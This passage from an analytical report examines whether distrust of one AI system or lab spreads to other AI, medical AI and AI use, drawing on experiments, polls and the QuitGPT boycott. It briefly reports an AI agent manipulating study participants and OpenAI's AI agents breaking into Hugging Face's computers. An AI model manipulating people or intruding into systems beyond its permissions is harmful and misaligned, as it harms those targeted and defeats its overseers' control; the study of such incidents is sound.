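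This offence resembles the break-in in the hospital example much more than a miscalculated benefit does, because the assistant meant to do harm. But the ratings are moral judgements, and Manoli and colleagues collected them minutes after people read the story, without checking weeks later whether the suspicion had lasted. They also dropped 182 of the 866 people they recruited for the second study, for unfinished answers or failed comprehension checks, so those who remained probably read more carefully than most people read the news.

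### Would people refuse a service?

Longoni and colleagues asked about this in Studies 6a to 6c. After reading about a failure by an algorithm or a person, people rated how willing they would be to apply for a service they needed if their own state used an algorithm (or a person) to run it. Higher ratings mean *less* willingness to apply.

| Service | People | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed |
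|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 299 | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash aid for poor families with children | 201 | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Help with a consumer complaint | 200 | 4.36 | 3.56 |

All three gaps are statistically significant. For cash aid, Longoni and colleagues recruited only pregnant women and parents of children under 18, who could more easily imagine needing it. People's reluctance seems to have depended on what they would lose by not using the service. Most were still inclined to apply for disability benefits, but they leaned slightly against filing a complaint that an algorithm would handle.

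Transference, the expectation of another failure, accounts for only part of that reluctance. In the mediation analyses, it accounted for 0.13 of the 0.52-point gap for disability benefits, 0.31 of 1.04 for cash aid and 0.19 of 0.80 for complaints, or about a quarter to a third. The rest could come from something simpler, such as people not wanting an algorithm to decide their case at all. The pattern was similar in an additional study of police departments that use algorithms to monitor and prevent child abuse. Trust in a second police department was 2.52 out of 7 after an algorithm failed and 4.02 after a person did, but transference accounted for only 0.36 of that 1.5-point difference.

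More people also tend to express reluctance than actually refuse, as happened with the Covid-19 and flu vaccines. Since these participants could only choose whether to apply, the studies can't show whether they would have switched to a rival service, as car buyers sometimes do.

### What happens when people use the systems

A few experiments had people use an AI system instead of reading about one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use the same scripted AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Each time, they could accept its output or act on their own. People who rated the AI's accuracy 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it only 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Some of that link may be optimism, since people who trusted automation more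 in general also started with higher expectations.

Even when the system stayed the same, most of what people had learned about its accuracy did not carry over to the next task. Even less should usually carry over to a different company's system built for another purpose. But distrust from a scandal might carry over more than distrust from a run of wrong answers if people take the scandal as a sign of what AI is like. Biswas and colleagues also found that people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main influence on whether they relied on it. People who came to expect less of the AI also used it less, which supports the last step in the chain from anger to use.

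*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment with 577 people in which an AI made errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of the diagrams it drew. People used that one system less when they saw more errors. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones, although an easy mistake might seem to reveal more about a system's competence.

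*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) tests whether one algorithm's poor performance puts people off unrelated ones. Biswas and colleagues report that it did, partly because participants lost confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. The experiment is closer to the hospital case than the Longoni studies are, because in those studies the second algorithm always did much the same job as the first.

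In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), participants interacted with an AI agent that tried to manipulate them. The interface showed one group the manipulation as it happened, while the other group learned about it only afterwards. Trust in AI in general fell in both groups on all four measures. The group shown the manipulation live also trusted the agent's intentions less than the other group did (3.51 against 5.02). But the study had no group with an honest agent, and a talk at the end about how AI can manipulate people might lower trust in AI by itself.

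People who experience an adviser's error firsthand don't always lose more trust in a machine than in a person. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* reports a loan-decision experiment in which about 280 participants relied less on an adviser that had made an error. The drop was no greater when they believed the adviser was an AI than when they believed it was a person, though they trusted the human adviser more overall. The result concerns only the adviser that failed, so it doesn't contradict transference between AI systems.

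### Distrust that passes from person to person

In all these experiments people judged alone, whereas Duan et al. studied how distrust spreads between people who work with AI. They linked two teams, each with two people and an AI, in a simulated reconnaissance task with remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI teammate spread more easily than trust, both within and between teams. Within a team, people formed their view of the AI by working with it. Between teams, word of mouth mattered more, and people reacted to whoever passed on the distrust in ways that favoured their own team.

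The experiment had only 40 participants, so it can show little more than the direction of the effect. That direction fits the evidence from Pakistan on news heard from relatives and religious leaders. The result also suggests that online experiments may understate spillover, because their participants never hear a friend repeat the story.

### When a company is at fault

A company breaking a promise is different from a system making a wrong calculation, and Longoni and colleagues tested the difference in another study. They told 299 people about the same botched unemployment benefits, and blamed an algorithm, a person or a brand. People then rated how likely another algorithm, person or brand was to fail in the same way.

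The rating was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. People assumed that humans had made most of the brand's decisions, so they generalised its failure no more than they generalised a single employee's. If this pattern holds, distrust after a lab scandal would spread further when people blame AI than when they blame humans. For example, people may blame AI and distrust other AI systems if a lab's AI agents break into another firm's computers. If executives quietly weaken a safety pledge, people may blame the executives instead and be less likely to distrust AI breast-screening software.

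*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) describes an experiment about a technician who worked with AI support. The technician's errors lowered people's trust in the technician but had no significant effect on their trust in the AI. With 219 participants, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

A company may benefit from blaming its algorithm for a failure. Longoni and colleagues cite work by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, who found that people think less badly of a brand when an algorithm caused the harm than when a person did. If both findings hold, a company that blames its algorithm protects its own brand but reduces trust in algorithms that others use. Companies that overstate what their AI can do may not get this benefit. De Freitas (2025), in *Don't Let an AI Failure Harm Your Brand*, warns managers that people blame such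 companies more after a failure.

The most useful experiment on deliberate misconduct concerns solar panels. Chang and Rim (2026), in *Systemic Attribution Explanation for Negative Crisis Spillover*, told 209 people that a fictional company, BrightMingle, had claimed its panels were 32% efficient when the true figure was 13%. One group had first read that BrightMingle had done this before, another had first read that the practice was common across the industry, and a third read only about the new scandal.

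Compared with people who read only about the new scandal, those who knew of BrightMingle's record blamed the industry less, by 0.67 points on a seven-point scale, and those who knew the practice was common blamed the industry more, by 0.60 points. The more people blamed the industry, the more they expected the same from other solar firms and the less they trusted those firms. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, about a failure of competence instead of honesty.

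When one company has repeated scandals, its competitors can suffer less, because people decide that the company itself is bad. Frontier labs would do the most harm to other AI makers if several labs had similar scandals. Chang and Rim chose an obscure industry and an invented name to keep existing opinions from interfering, so their results may not apply well to companies as well known as OpenAI. They also had no control group that read about no scandal, so the total damage to the solar industry is unknown.

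Wang and Laufer write that after the US Federal Trade Commission sued a company called Air AI for exaggerating what its customers would earn, commentators began to question other AI firms that made similar claims. They also write that when Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI over its use of personal data, European worries extended to other American technology companies. They did not measure whether the other companies lost users in either case.

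## Does distrust of AI companies carry over to medical and scientific uses of AI?

In the experiments, people thought worse of other AI systems minutes after reading about one that failed. Surveys can't measure a reaction that quick, but they can show whether a public that distrusts AI companies also objects to AI in hospitals and weather forecasting. If the distrust carried over in full, people would be about as negative about those uses as about the companies. Most of the polling is American, and it shows wide support for some uses and strong resistance to others.

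### Opinion of AI in general

More Americans are negative than positive about AI, however pollsters word the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for Our World in Data. All five picked people at random instead of letting volunteers sign up. Polls of volunteers can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a random sample.

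| Pollster (2026) | People | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited than concerned |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | 55% expect more harm | 34% expect more good |
| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 57% bad for society | 42% good for society |

The other two surveys, by Gallup with Bentley University and by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, also found more negative views than positive ones. Pew found so few positive views partly because it offered a middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of respondents chose.

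People are less gloomy about AI's effect on their own lives than about its effect on society. The October Ipsos poll found an almost even split on whether AI was good or bad for people personally. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) found a similar difference when it asked 5,119 adults in February about the next 20 years. For society, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect and 16% a positive one, compared with 31% and 23% for themselves. But people also tend to rate their own finances above the national economy, and their own streets as safer than the country's, so the difference may be weak evidence that they separate useful AI tools from AI as a whole.

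### Opinion of the companies and their leaders

In the February survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. Both figures were the same in August 2024. In a CNN poll reported by Good Morning America, 69% had little or no trust in AI developers to act in their users' interests.

Three in five Britons do not view the big AI companies favorably, according to YouGov polling reported by Hale (2026) in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) describes surveys on both sides of the Atlantic in which people also distrust the technology executives who promote AI.

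Pew's question is a loose measure of distrust in frontier labs, because respondents could take "US companies" that "develop and use" AI to include banks, employers or health insurers.

Pew also asked people to name the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29%, and only 1% named anything medical. Chatbots are the frontier labs' best-known products, so a leaflet that calls breast-screening software "AI-powered" probably reminds more patients of ChatGPT than of other medical software. A scandal at a lab can therefore come to mind easily, though patients won't necessarily see it as relevant to the software. Only 1% named technology companies, but Pew had asked for a type of AI, not a company.

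### Support for particular uses

Large majorities of Americans support some scientific and security uses of AI. In a 2025 Pew survey, 74% thought AI should play a role in weather forecasting and 70% thought it should help to detect financial crime, according to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025). Respondents were also comfortable with AI helping to develop new medicines, but most did not want it involved in relationships or religion. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI that year, so many of them must have supported its use in forecasting.

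Support for medical AI depends on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports the views of 3,488 people in Pew's June survey on using AI for eight healthcare tasks. For translation for a patient, 52% were open to AI if a human did a final review, another 26% were open to AI working alone, and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more accepted AI with human review for analysing and explaining scans and lab tests. But 46% wanted AI to have no part in decisions on insurance claims, and only 5% would let it make them alone.

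The insurance result may have little to do with AI companies. Many Americans already expect insurers to refuse claims, and would worry about a program that refuses them faster, whoever made it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies from many countries, suggests that trust in a diagnostic tool may similarly come partly from trust in the healthcare system that uses it. The review also found that people tend to view AI more favourably when it adds to human skill, as in diagnosis, than when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance.

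People also answer differently when a pollster asks about a specific tool. Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023) found that in December 2022, 60% of Americans would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI to diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Yet in the same survey, 65% wanted AI used in their own skin cancer screening, and 55% thought it would make diagnoses more accurate. Since 60% and 65% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of Americans were uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI but wanted it in their skin cancer screening.

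The other named tools were less popular, with 40% wanting AI-driven robots in their own surgery, 31% wanting AI to help set their pain medication, and 20% willing to use a chatbot for mental health support. Pew ran the survey about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the strong support for skin cancer screening predates nearly all the anger at the AI labs.

### A cervical cancer program

*Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT* (Sobolev and Sleboda, 2025) used American survey data from 2024 to compare trust in AI diagnosis with reactions to ChatGPT. Of 10,035 adults, only 15.1% trusted AI to give a health diagnosis at least as much as they trusted a human expert. The rest trusted it less or were not sure.

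A smaller group of 713 people read a short description of a computer program that finds precancerous changes in images of the cervix, then rated five statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). The average rating was 3.71 for the statement that the program could help the human race, 3.32 for being excited, 3.18 for trusting it and 2.54 for being afraid.

These reactions are warmer, but the two questions are hard to compare. In the first, people had to choose between AI and an expert, and someone could trust the program and still trust a doctor more. The description was also flattering. It presented the program as accurate, with the potential to "revolutionize" screening, and didn't mention a company. Even so, average trust was barely above the midpoint of 3.

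Sobolev and Sleboda found that people who trusted AI diagnosis in general also trusted the cervical program more, but the link was weak. General trust, experience with chatbots, age, sex and education together accounted for only 10% of the variation in trust in the program. The link could be weak partly because Sobolev and Sleboda measured general trust with a single question and reduced the answers to yes or no.

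Experience with the frontier labs' products was associated with more trust in medical AI. People who had used chatbots such as ChatGPT had 90% higher odds of trusting AI diagnosis than people who had never heard of them. For example, if 10% of those who had never heard of chatbots trusted AI diagnosis, about 17% of otherwise similar users would. Good experiences with a chatbot may make people more willing to accept a program that reads medical scans, which would be a beneficial spillover. But people who like new technology are more likely both to try chatbots and to trust medical AI, and a survey of this kind can't separate the two explanations.

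### What patients look for in medical AI

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University tested what makes people accept medical AI with a conjoint experiment, which asks people to choose between options that differ in several features at once. In December 2024 they showed 3,000 American adults pairs of imaginary medical visits. The visits differed in how accurate the AI was, whether a clinician was present, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Mayo Clinic or the local hospital had approved or certified the AI, and whether its training data were representative. Each person judged 12 visits, for 36,000 observations.

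Accuracy had the largest effect on whether people chose a visit, according to the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*. Describing the AI as at least as good as a specialist raised the probability of choosing one by up to 32.5%, and a clinician's presence raised it by 18.4%. FDA approval or hospital certification also helped.

This is encouraging for the hospital considering breast-screening software, because it can offer good test results and a radiologist's involvement. But while Muringai and colleagues varied who made the potatoes in their Canadian study, these researchers did not vary who made the AI, so they could not measure how much a link to an unpopular company would put people off. They also presented the accuracy as a fact. A real patient has to rely on a figure from the vendor or the hospital. If she has stopped trusting AI companies,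 she may not believe it, and high accuracy may then do little to persuade her.

### Do the people who distrust AI companies reject the tools?

To test this directly, researchers would ask the same people about AI companies, a specific tool and technology in general. They would then check whether, among people equally wary of technology, those who distrust the companies are more likely to reject the tool. None of the surveys described here reports that comparison.

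The closest result concerns attitudes to AI in general and the use of chatbots. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found that 21% of people who were more concerned than excited about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 60% of those who were more excited. The gap is large, but AI labs build most popular chatbots, so people who avoid them may be responding to the lab that would receive their medical details. The comparison also doesn't control for age, income or a general dislike of technology.

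Such allowances can change the answer completely. In the invented example below, half of 2,000 people are wary of all new technology. Of the wary people, 60% refuse to let software read their scans, compared with 20% of the others. Within each group, the refusal rate is the same whatever people think of AI companies.

| | Distrust AI companies | Trust AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Wary of technology | 480 of 800 refuse (60%) | 120 of 200 refuse (60%) |
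| Not wary | 60 of 300 refuse (20%) | 140 of 700 refuse (20%) |
| Everyone | 540 of 1,100 refuse (49%) | 260 of 900 refuse (29%) |

Wary people are more likely both to distrust AI companies and to refuse the scan software. Overall poll totals would therefore show people who distrust the companies refusing the software 20 points more often, even though no one's opinion of the companies affects their choice.

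Controlling for general wariness of technology can also hide a real effect. Suppose a lab's scandal makes people wary of technology in general, and that wariness leads them to refuse an AI-read scan. A researcher who compares only equally wary people will find no effect, because the scandal changed people's decisions by making them wary. She would need to know how wary people were before the scandal.

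Even if a link remained after a fair comparison, it would not show which attitude came first. A patient who disliked having a machine read her scan may have decided afterwards that AI companies are reckless. Some of the people Pew surveyed about chatbots may be excited about AI because a chatbot helped them understand a lab result.

Politics can also change trust even when companies behave the same way. Good Morning America reported that between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% to 74%, while the share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. Trust in AI companies could shift in the same way as those companies grow closer to one party or fall out with it.

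Pew asked about confidence in companies in February 2026 and about medical AI in June, drawing on the same panel both times. Many people probably answered both surveys, so Pew could check whether those who distrusted companies in February were less comfortable with medical AI in June.

### Did opinion of medical AI fall as well?

General wariness explains the answers in a single survey better than it explains changes over time. Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans whether AI makes them more concerned or more excited. The concerned share was 37% in November 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by August 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, according to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). The jump came as chatbots became widely known, and over the same months the share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% to 33%.

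Pew asked about AI in medicine and AI in general in the same weeks of December 2022 and June 2026, so the two trends are easy to compare.

| | December 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 38% | 52% |
| AI in medicine will lead to worse health for patients | 33% | 36% |
| AI in medicine will lead to better health for patients | 38% | 37% |
| Uncomfortable with AI in their own care | 60% | 60% |
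| Comfortable with AI in their own care | 39% | 30% |

Concern about AI rose by 14 points, while the share expecting worse health rose by only 3, which Yam and colleagues describe as largely unchanged. Little, if any, of the increase in general concern seems to have carried over to medicine.

The comfort figures are less reassuring than they look, because 10% of people answered "not sure" in 2026, while almost nobody in 2022 fell outside the two main answers. Among people who chose comfortable or uncomfortable, the uncomfortable share rose from 61% to 67%. Part of that rise may come from the "not sure" answer, if it drew mainly people who would otherwise have chosen comfortable.

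A flat trend can also hide spillover, just as a rising total can in the example of the invented towns with and without news coverage. The case for medical AI grew stronger over these years. Sobolev and Sleboda note that by 2025 the FDA had authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them in the previous three years. Opinion of medical AI might have improved if opinion of AI in general had not soured.

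### Young people turned against both

Younger and older adults also moved in opposite directions, which the national average does not show. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to worse health for patients rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. Among people aged 65 and over, the share expecting *better* health rose by 8 points to 42%. Hispanic and Black adults also became more pessimistic, by 11 and 12 points respectively.

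Young adults used to be among the most open to AI in their own care. Now 68% of those under 30 are uncomfortable with it, compared with 57% of those over 65, according to Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026) to the Pew report. Young adults are also the most negative about AI in general. ABC News reported that in the October Ipsos poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over.

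We would expect this pattern if dislike of AI in general spreads to medicine, since the people who dislike AI most also became more negative about its medical use. It is the best sign of category contagion in these surveys, though not a strong one. Young people have other reasons to be pessimistic about AI, especially about jobs, and they use chatbots more, so some may have lost trust after seeing errors themselves. The group has also changed, because everyone who was 27 or older in 2022 has since turned 30 and left it. Nothing in the figures links the change to frontier labs' behavior rather than to AI's possible effects on young people's careers.

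### Did opinion move after a scandal?

Pew asks its question on concern about once a year, too seldom to capture the reaction to any one event. A rougher comparison is possible for July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Five months earlier, 63% of Americans had told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly. In October, 64% told AP-NORC, another pollster, that it was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Because the two pollsters worded the question differently, a shift of a few points in either direction could have gone undetected, but a large jump would probably have shown.

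YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which reports a September poll, found a rise in concern that Roser's comparison did not, even though many respondents also expected large benefits. In the poll, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans. YouGov's figures are somewhat less dependable because it recruits volunteers, and Roser left panels of that kind out of his comparison. But the two results could both be right. People who already thought in February that AI was moving too fast can't express more alarm on that question, but they can go from calling the risks serious to calling them very serious.

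Neither poll measures opinion about medical tools. Pew published its results on AI in healthcare on 29 October but interviewed people from 22 to 28 June, so the 60% who were uncomfortable with AI in their own care answered before the break-in.

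## Has the backlash reduced the use of AI?

Americans' use of AI grew over the same months as their dislike of it. Quinnipiac University's March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), repeats several questions from April 2025.

| | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| Have used AI to analyse data | 17% | 27% |
| Have used AI to create images | 16% | 24% |
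| Have never used AI tools | 33% | 27% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| Expect AI to do more harm than good in education | 54% | 64% |

Other surveys show the same split over a longer period. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that the share of Americans who call themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% this year, while more people came to think AI does more harm than good. *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites figures showing that the share of American workers who use AI on the job doubled to 40% between 2023 and 2025.

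The Quinnipiac figures can't show whether people gave up AI, because Quinnipiac asked whether they had ever used it. Someone who stopped using AI in February would still have answered yes in March. The figure for workers measures current use, but it ends in 2025, before the worst of the backlash. Use might also have grown even faster if people had liked AI more.

### Why people use what they distrust

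Only 21% of Americans trust AI's answers most or almost all of the time, about the same as a year earlier, yet 51% have used AI for research. People can use AI without trusting it. They can ask a chatbot where to start and then check its answers, or have it draft an email and read the draft before sending it.

Work is another reason people keep using AI. Half of employed Americans with a college degree use AI in their jobs, compared with 22% of those without one, according to Quinnipiac University. Many did not choose the tool. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports that only 28% of people with a paid plan for Microsoft's Copilot pay for it themselves, while an employer or school provides it for the rest. An office worker may therefore keep using Copilot even if she distrusts Microsoft. These figures don't show how many workers have to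 use the tool.

Quitting would also do little about the things people are angry about. Closing an account does not stop a data centre, and someone who expects AI to destroy jobs may decide to learn to use it. The pollster Cyrus Beschloss said in October that people who call themselves "anti-AI in general" are all using it, according to TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026). He was exaggerating, since about a quarter of Americans say they have never used AI.

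In the Quinnipiac poll, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to be very concerned about AI (49% to 28%), but employed Democrats were also more likely than employed Republicans to use it at work (41% to 33%). Part of the reason is that more Democrats have office jobs. Any effect of dislike on use is weaker than the effect of having a job where AI is useful.

### The campaign to quit ChatGPT

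A boycott of one lab is a better test than a national trend of whether distrust spreads, because people who quit its chatbot can either stop using chatbots (contagion) or move to a rival (competition).

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. The Defense Department had agreed to similar limits in that deal, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), but many people saw the deal as a betrayal. QuitGPT, an existing campaign that urges people to delete ChatGPT, gained about 10,000 Instagram followers.

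Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often on the Saturday as on the Friday, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). One-star reviews rose almost ninefold. Yet the number of Americans using the app each day was only 2% lower than a week earlier. Most people who were angry enough to write a review probably either had not been heavy users or did not stop using the app.

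ChatGPT's rivals gained downloads. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart that Saturday, and on 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time. Downloads of Gemini also grew faster than usual, although Google had no part in the dispute. This is what the competition effect predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with contagion, which should have hurt Google and Anthropic too.

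Some of Claude's new users were not leaving another product. Its US downloads had already jumped 37% on the Friday, the day before ChatGPT uninstalls surged, so people may have been rewarding Anthropic's refusal or hearing of Claude for the first time. Claude also gained too few users to have absorbed everyone who left ChatGPT. Lee puts ChatGPT's mobile audience at 60 times Claude's. If that ratio holds in the United States, 2% of ChatGPT's users would outnumber everyone on Claude's app, whose daily users grew by only about 27% over those three days. The others may have switched to Gemini or stopped using AI apps, or the 2% may be ordinary week-to-week variation.

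Visits to Claude's website kept growing, from 203 million in January to 288 million in February and 722 million in March, according to *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026). The boycott can't explain the rise before the last days of February, and it was not the only cause afterwards. ChatGPT users were also complaining about its writing, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the company had "screwed up", according to Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*. Claude's free version had also just gained features that were previously paid. Tom's Guide describes the boycott as "pro-alternatives rather than anti-AI", and the organisers directed people to named competitors.

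YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* uses payment records to follow 2,439 Americans who were paying for both ChatGPT and Claude at the end of December 2025. By the end of June, 24.7% were paying only for Claude, 5.0% only for ChatGPT, and fewer than 3% for neither. But people who pay for two chatbots are enthusiasts, and the least likely to leave AI altogether. Of the 40,857 who had paid for ChatGPT but not Claude, about a fifth had stopped paying for it by June, and the records don't show what, if anything, they used instead. There is also no earlier six-month period for comparison, so it is unclear whether a fifth is unusual.

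### How large was the boycott, and how long did it last?

The QuitGPT campaign counted 700,000 people who had joined and later more than 1.2 million, according to a forum post, *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. These are the campaign's own figures, and people who joined may not have stopped using ChatGPT. Ten million weekly users would be about 1% of ChatGPT's total, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so even 1.2 million people leaving would be roughly 0.1%. ChatGPT had a much larger loss before the boycott, when its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69% in January 2025 to 45% in January 2026, mostly because competitors had improved.

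*A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026) reports that the campaign was still going in June, when young activists were using OpenAI's plans for a stock-market launch to win attention. ChatGPT was still the most common main assistant that month in a survey of 1,999 American users of AI assistants by Zou, who works for the company Profound. In the previous month, 86% had used ChatGPT, and it was the main assistant for 58%, compared with 25% for Gemini and 7% for Claude. The survey included only AI users, so it can't count people who had quit AI entirely.

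Among Zou's respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT, 59% trusted Claude more. But users of each leading assistant were about equally likely to trust AI in general, at 35% to 37%. Trusting one lab less than another did not go with distrusting the technology, although people may also come to trust whichever product they have already chosen.

The forum post came from someone who thought the case for the boycott was decent, but who runs a health organisation that still used OpenAI's model in a tool to help with clinical decisions and had received free credits for it. Replacing the model in a medical tool is harder than switching chatbots because the tool has to be tested again, and in this case the organisation would also have to pay for the new model. Even people who agree with the boycott may therefore be less likely to give up tools built on the labs' models than the labs' own chatbots.

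In September, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a broader boycott in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus 2026), arguing that all the frontier labs are knowingly doing something dangerous without the public's consent. This boycott offers no approved rival to switch to, so if it succeeded, use of every chatbot should fall. The payment records and Zou's survey end in June, too early to show whether this has happened. Switching on principle has also become harder since November, when a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which attacked the company that had gained most from QuitGPT.

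### Does the word "AI" put buyers off?

People who boycott ChatGPT know which company they are angry with, but the hospital patient with the leaflet sees only the word "AI". Researchers have isolated the effect of that word by describing the same product or person with and without it.

Mesut Cicek, Dogan Gursoy and Lu Lu published six such experiments in 2024. Mentioning artificial intelligence in a product's description lowered people's intention to buy it, apparently because they had less emotional trust in it. The effect was stronger for risky products than for safe ones. Gursoy told Fortune (2024) that purchase intention fell "in every single case" when they wrote "AI" instead of "high tech". That comparison is slightly biased against AI, since "high tech" is a favorable description.

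People who admit to using AI are also trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. Trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it still fell.

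The loss of trust also persisted when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's work, so the hospital may not reassure patients by mentioning the radiologist. Human oversight did remove the extra suspicion of algorithms in the Longoni experiments, but those participants were predicting errors, whereas Schilke and Reimann's were judging a person who might have taken a shortcut.

The experiment most like the hospital's problem is about family doctors. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed 1,276 American adults an advertisement for a doctor. The advertisement either didn't mention AI or mentioned that the doctor used it for one purpose. Participants then rated the doctor from 1 to 5. The last column gives the effect on willingness to make an appointment as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average answers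 divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Advertisement | Trustworthiness | Willingness to make an appointment | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.88 | 3.61 | |
| AI for administration | 3.66 | 3.32 | 0.28 |
| AI for diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 | 0.40 |
| AI for treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 | 0.41 |

An effect of 0.40 means that, about 61% of the time, a random person who saw the plain advertisement would be more willing to book than a random person who saw the diagnosis advertisement. Using AI for paperwork also made people somewhat less willing to book, so they were not only worried about a machine making medical mistakes.

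A second experiment found the same result. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,030 Americans in November 2025, and doctors who used AI did worse on all ten measures. The penalty was larger among people under 45, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. Two researchers worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication. The second study also changed the comparison, setting doctors who use AI against doctors who "never" do, and a patient might read "never" as a selling point. The two studies therefore can't show whether the penalty grew during 2025.

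In the second study, the penalty for using AI was smallest when people were asked about money. Whether the doctor used AI explained about 7% of the variation in willingness to make an appointment, but only about 1% of the variation in what people would pay for one. People's estimates of a fair price vary a lot, which would lower the second figure even if the penalty were just as large.

Research on AI labels for online content is more mixed. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) found, in a random sample of 3,861 people, that the label made content seem less accurate but had few wider effects. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) reviews other work in which labels did not significantly change engagement with posts, but detailed disclosures by news outlets reduced trust and subscriptions.

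### When people spend real money

The studies of doctors and product descriptions all measure what people say they would do, as does Gartner's 2026 finding on consumers who prefer brands that avoid generative AI. Rejecting a hypothetical doctor has no consequences for the respondent. Two experiments with real money did not find a simple dislike of AI.

Conlon and Schwardmann had people design small computer games with an AI coding agent, and had an AI design others alone. Participants then bid their own money to play the games, but only some were told who had designed each one. Those who weren't told bid 6.8 cents more for the games the AI designed alone, compared with 6.0 cents more among those who were told, and the 0.8-cent difference could easily be chance. The participants who were told had noticed the information, since they later recalled the designer correctly for 93% of games. But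 every game involved some AI, and a bad game wastes only a minute of a player's time. Cicek and his colleagues would also have expected a weak effect for something so harmless.

Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, tested the label on a much bigger purchase, cars costing about $62,000 on average. They randomly varied how 152,634 users of an Asian car-buying site saw summaries of customer reviews. When a summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, labelling it "AI-Generated" raised requests for a dealer appointment by roughly a fifth but cut purchases by about half, from around one per thousand to one per two thousand.

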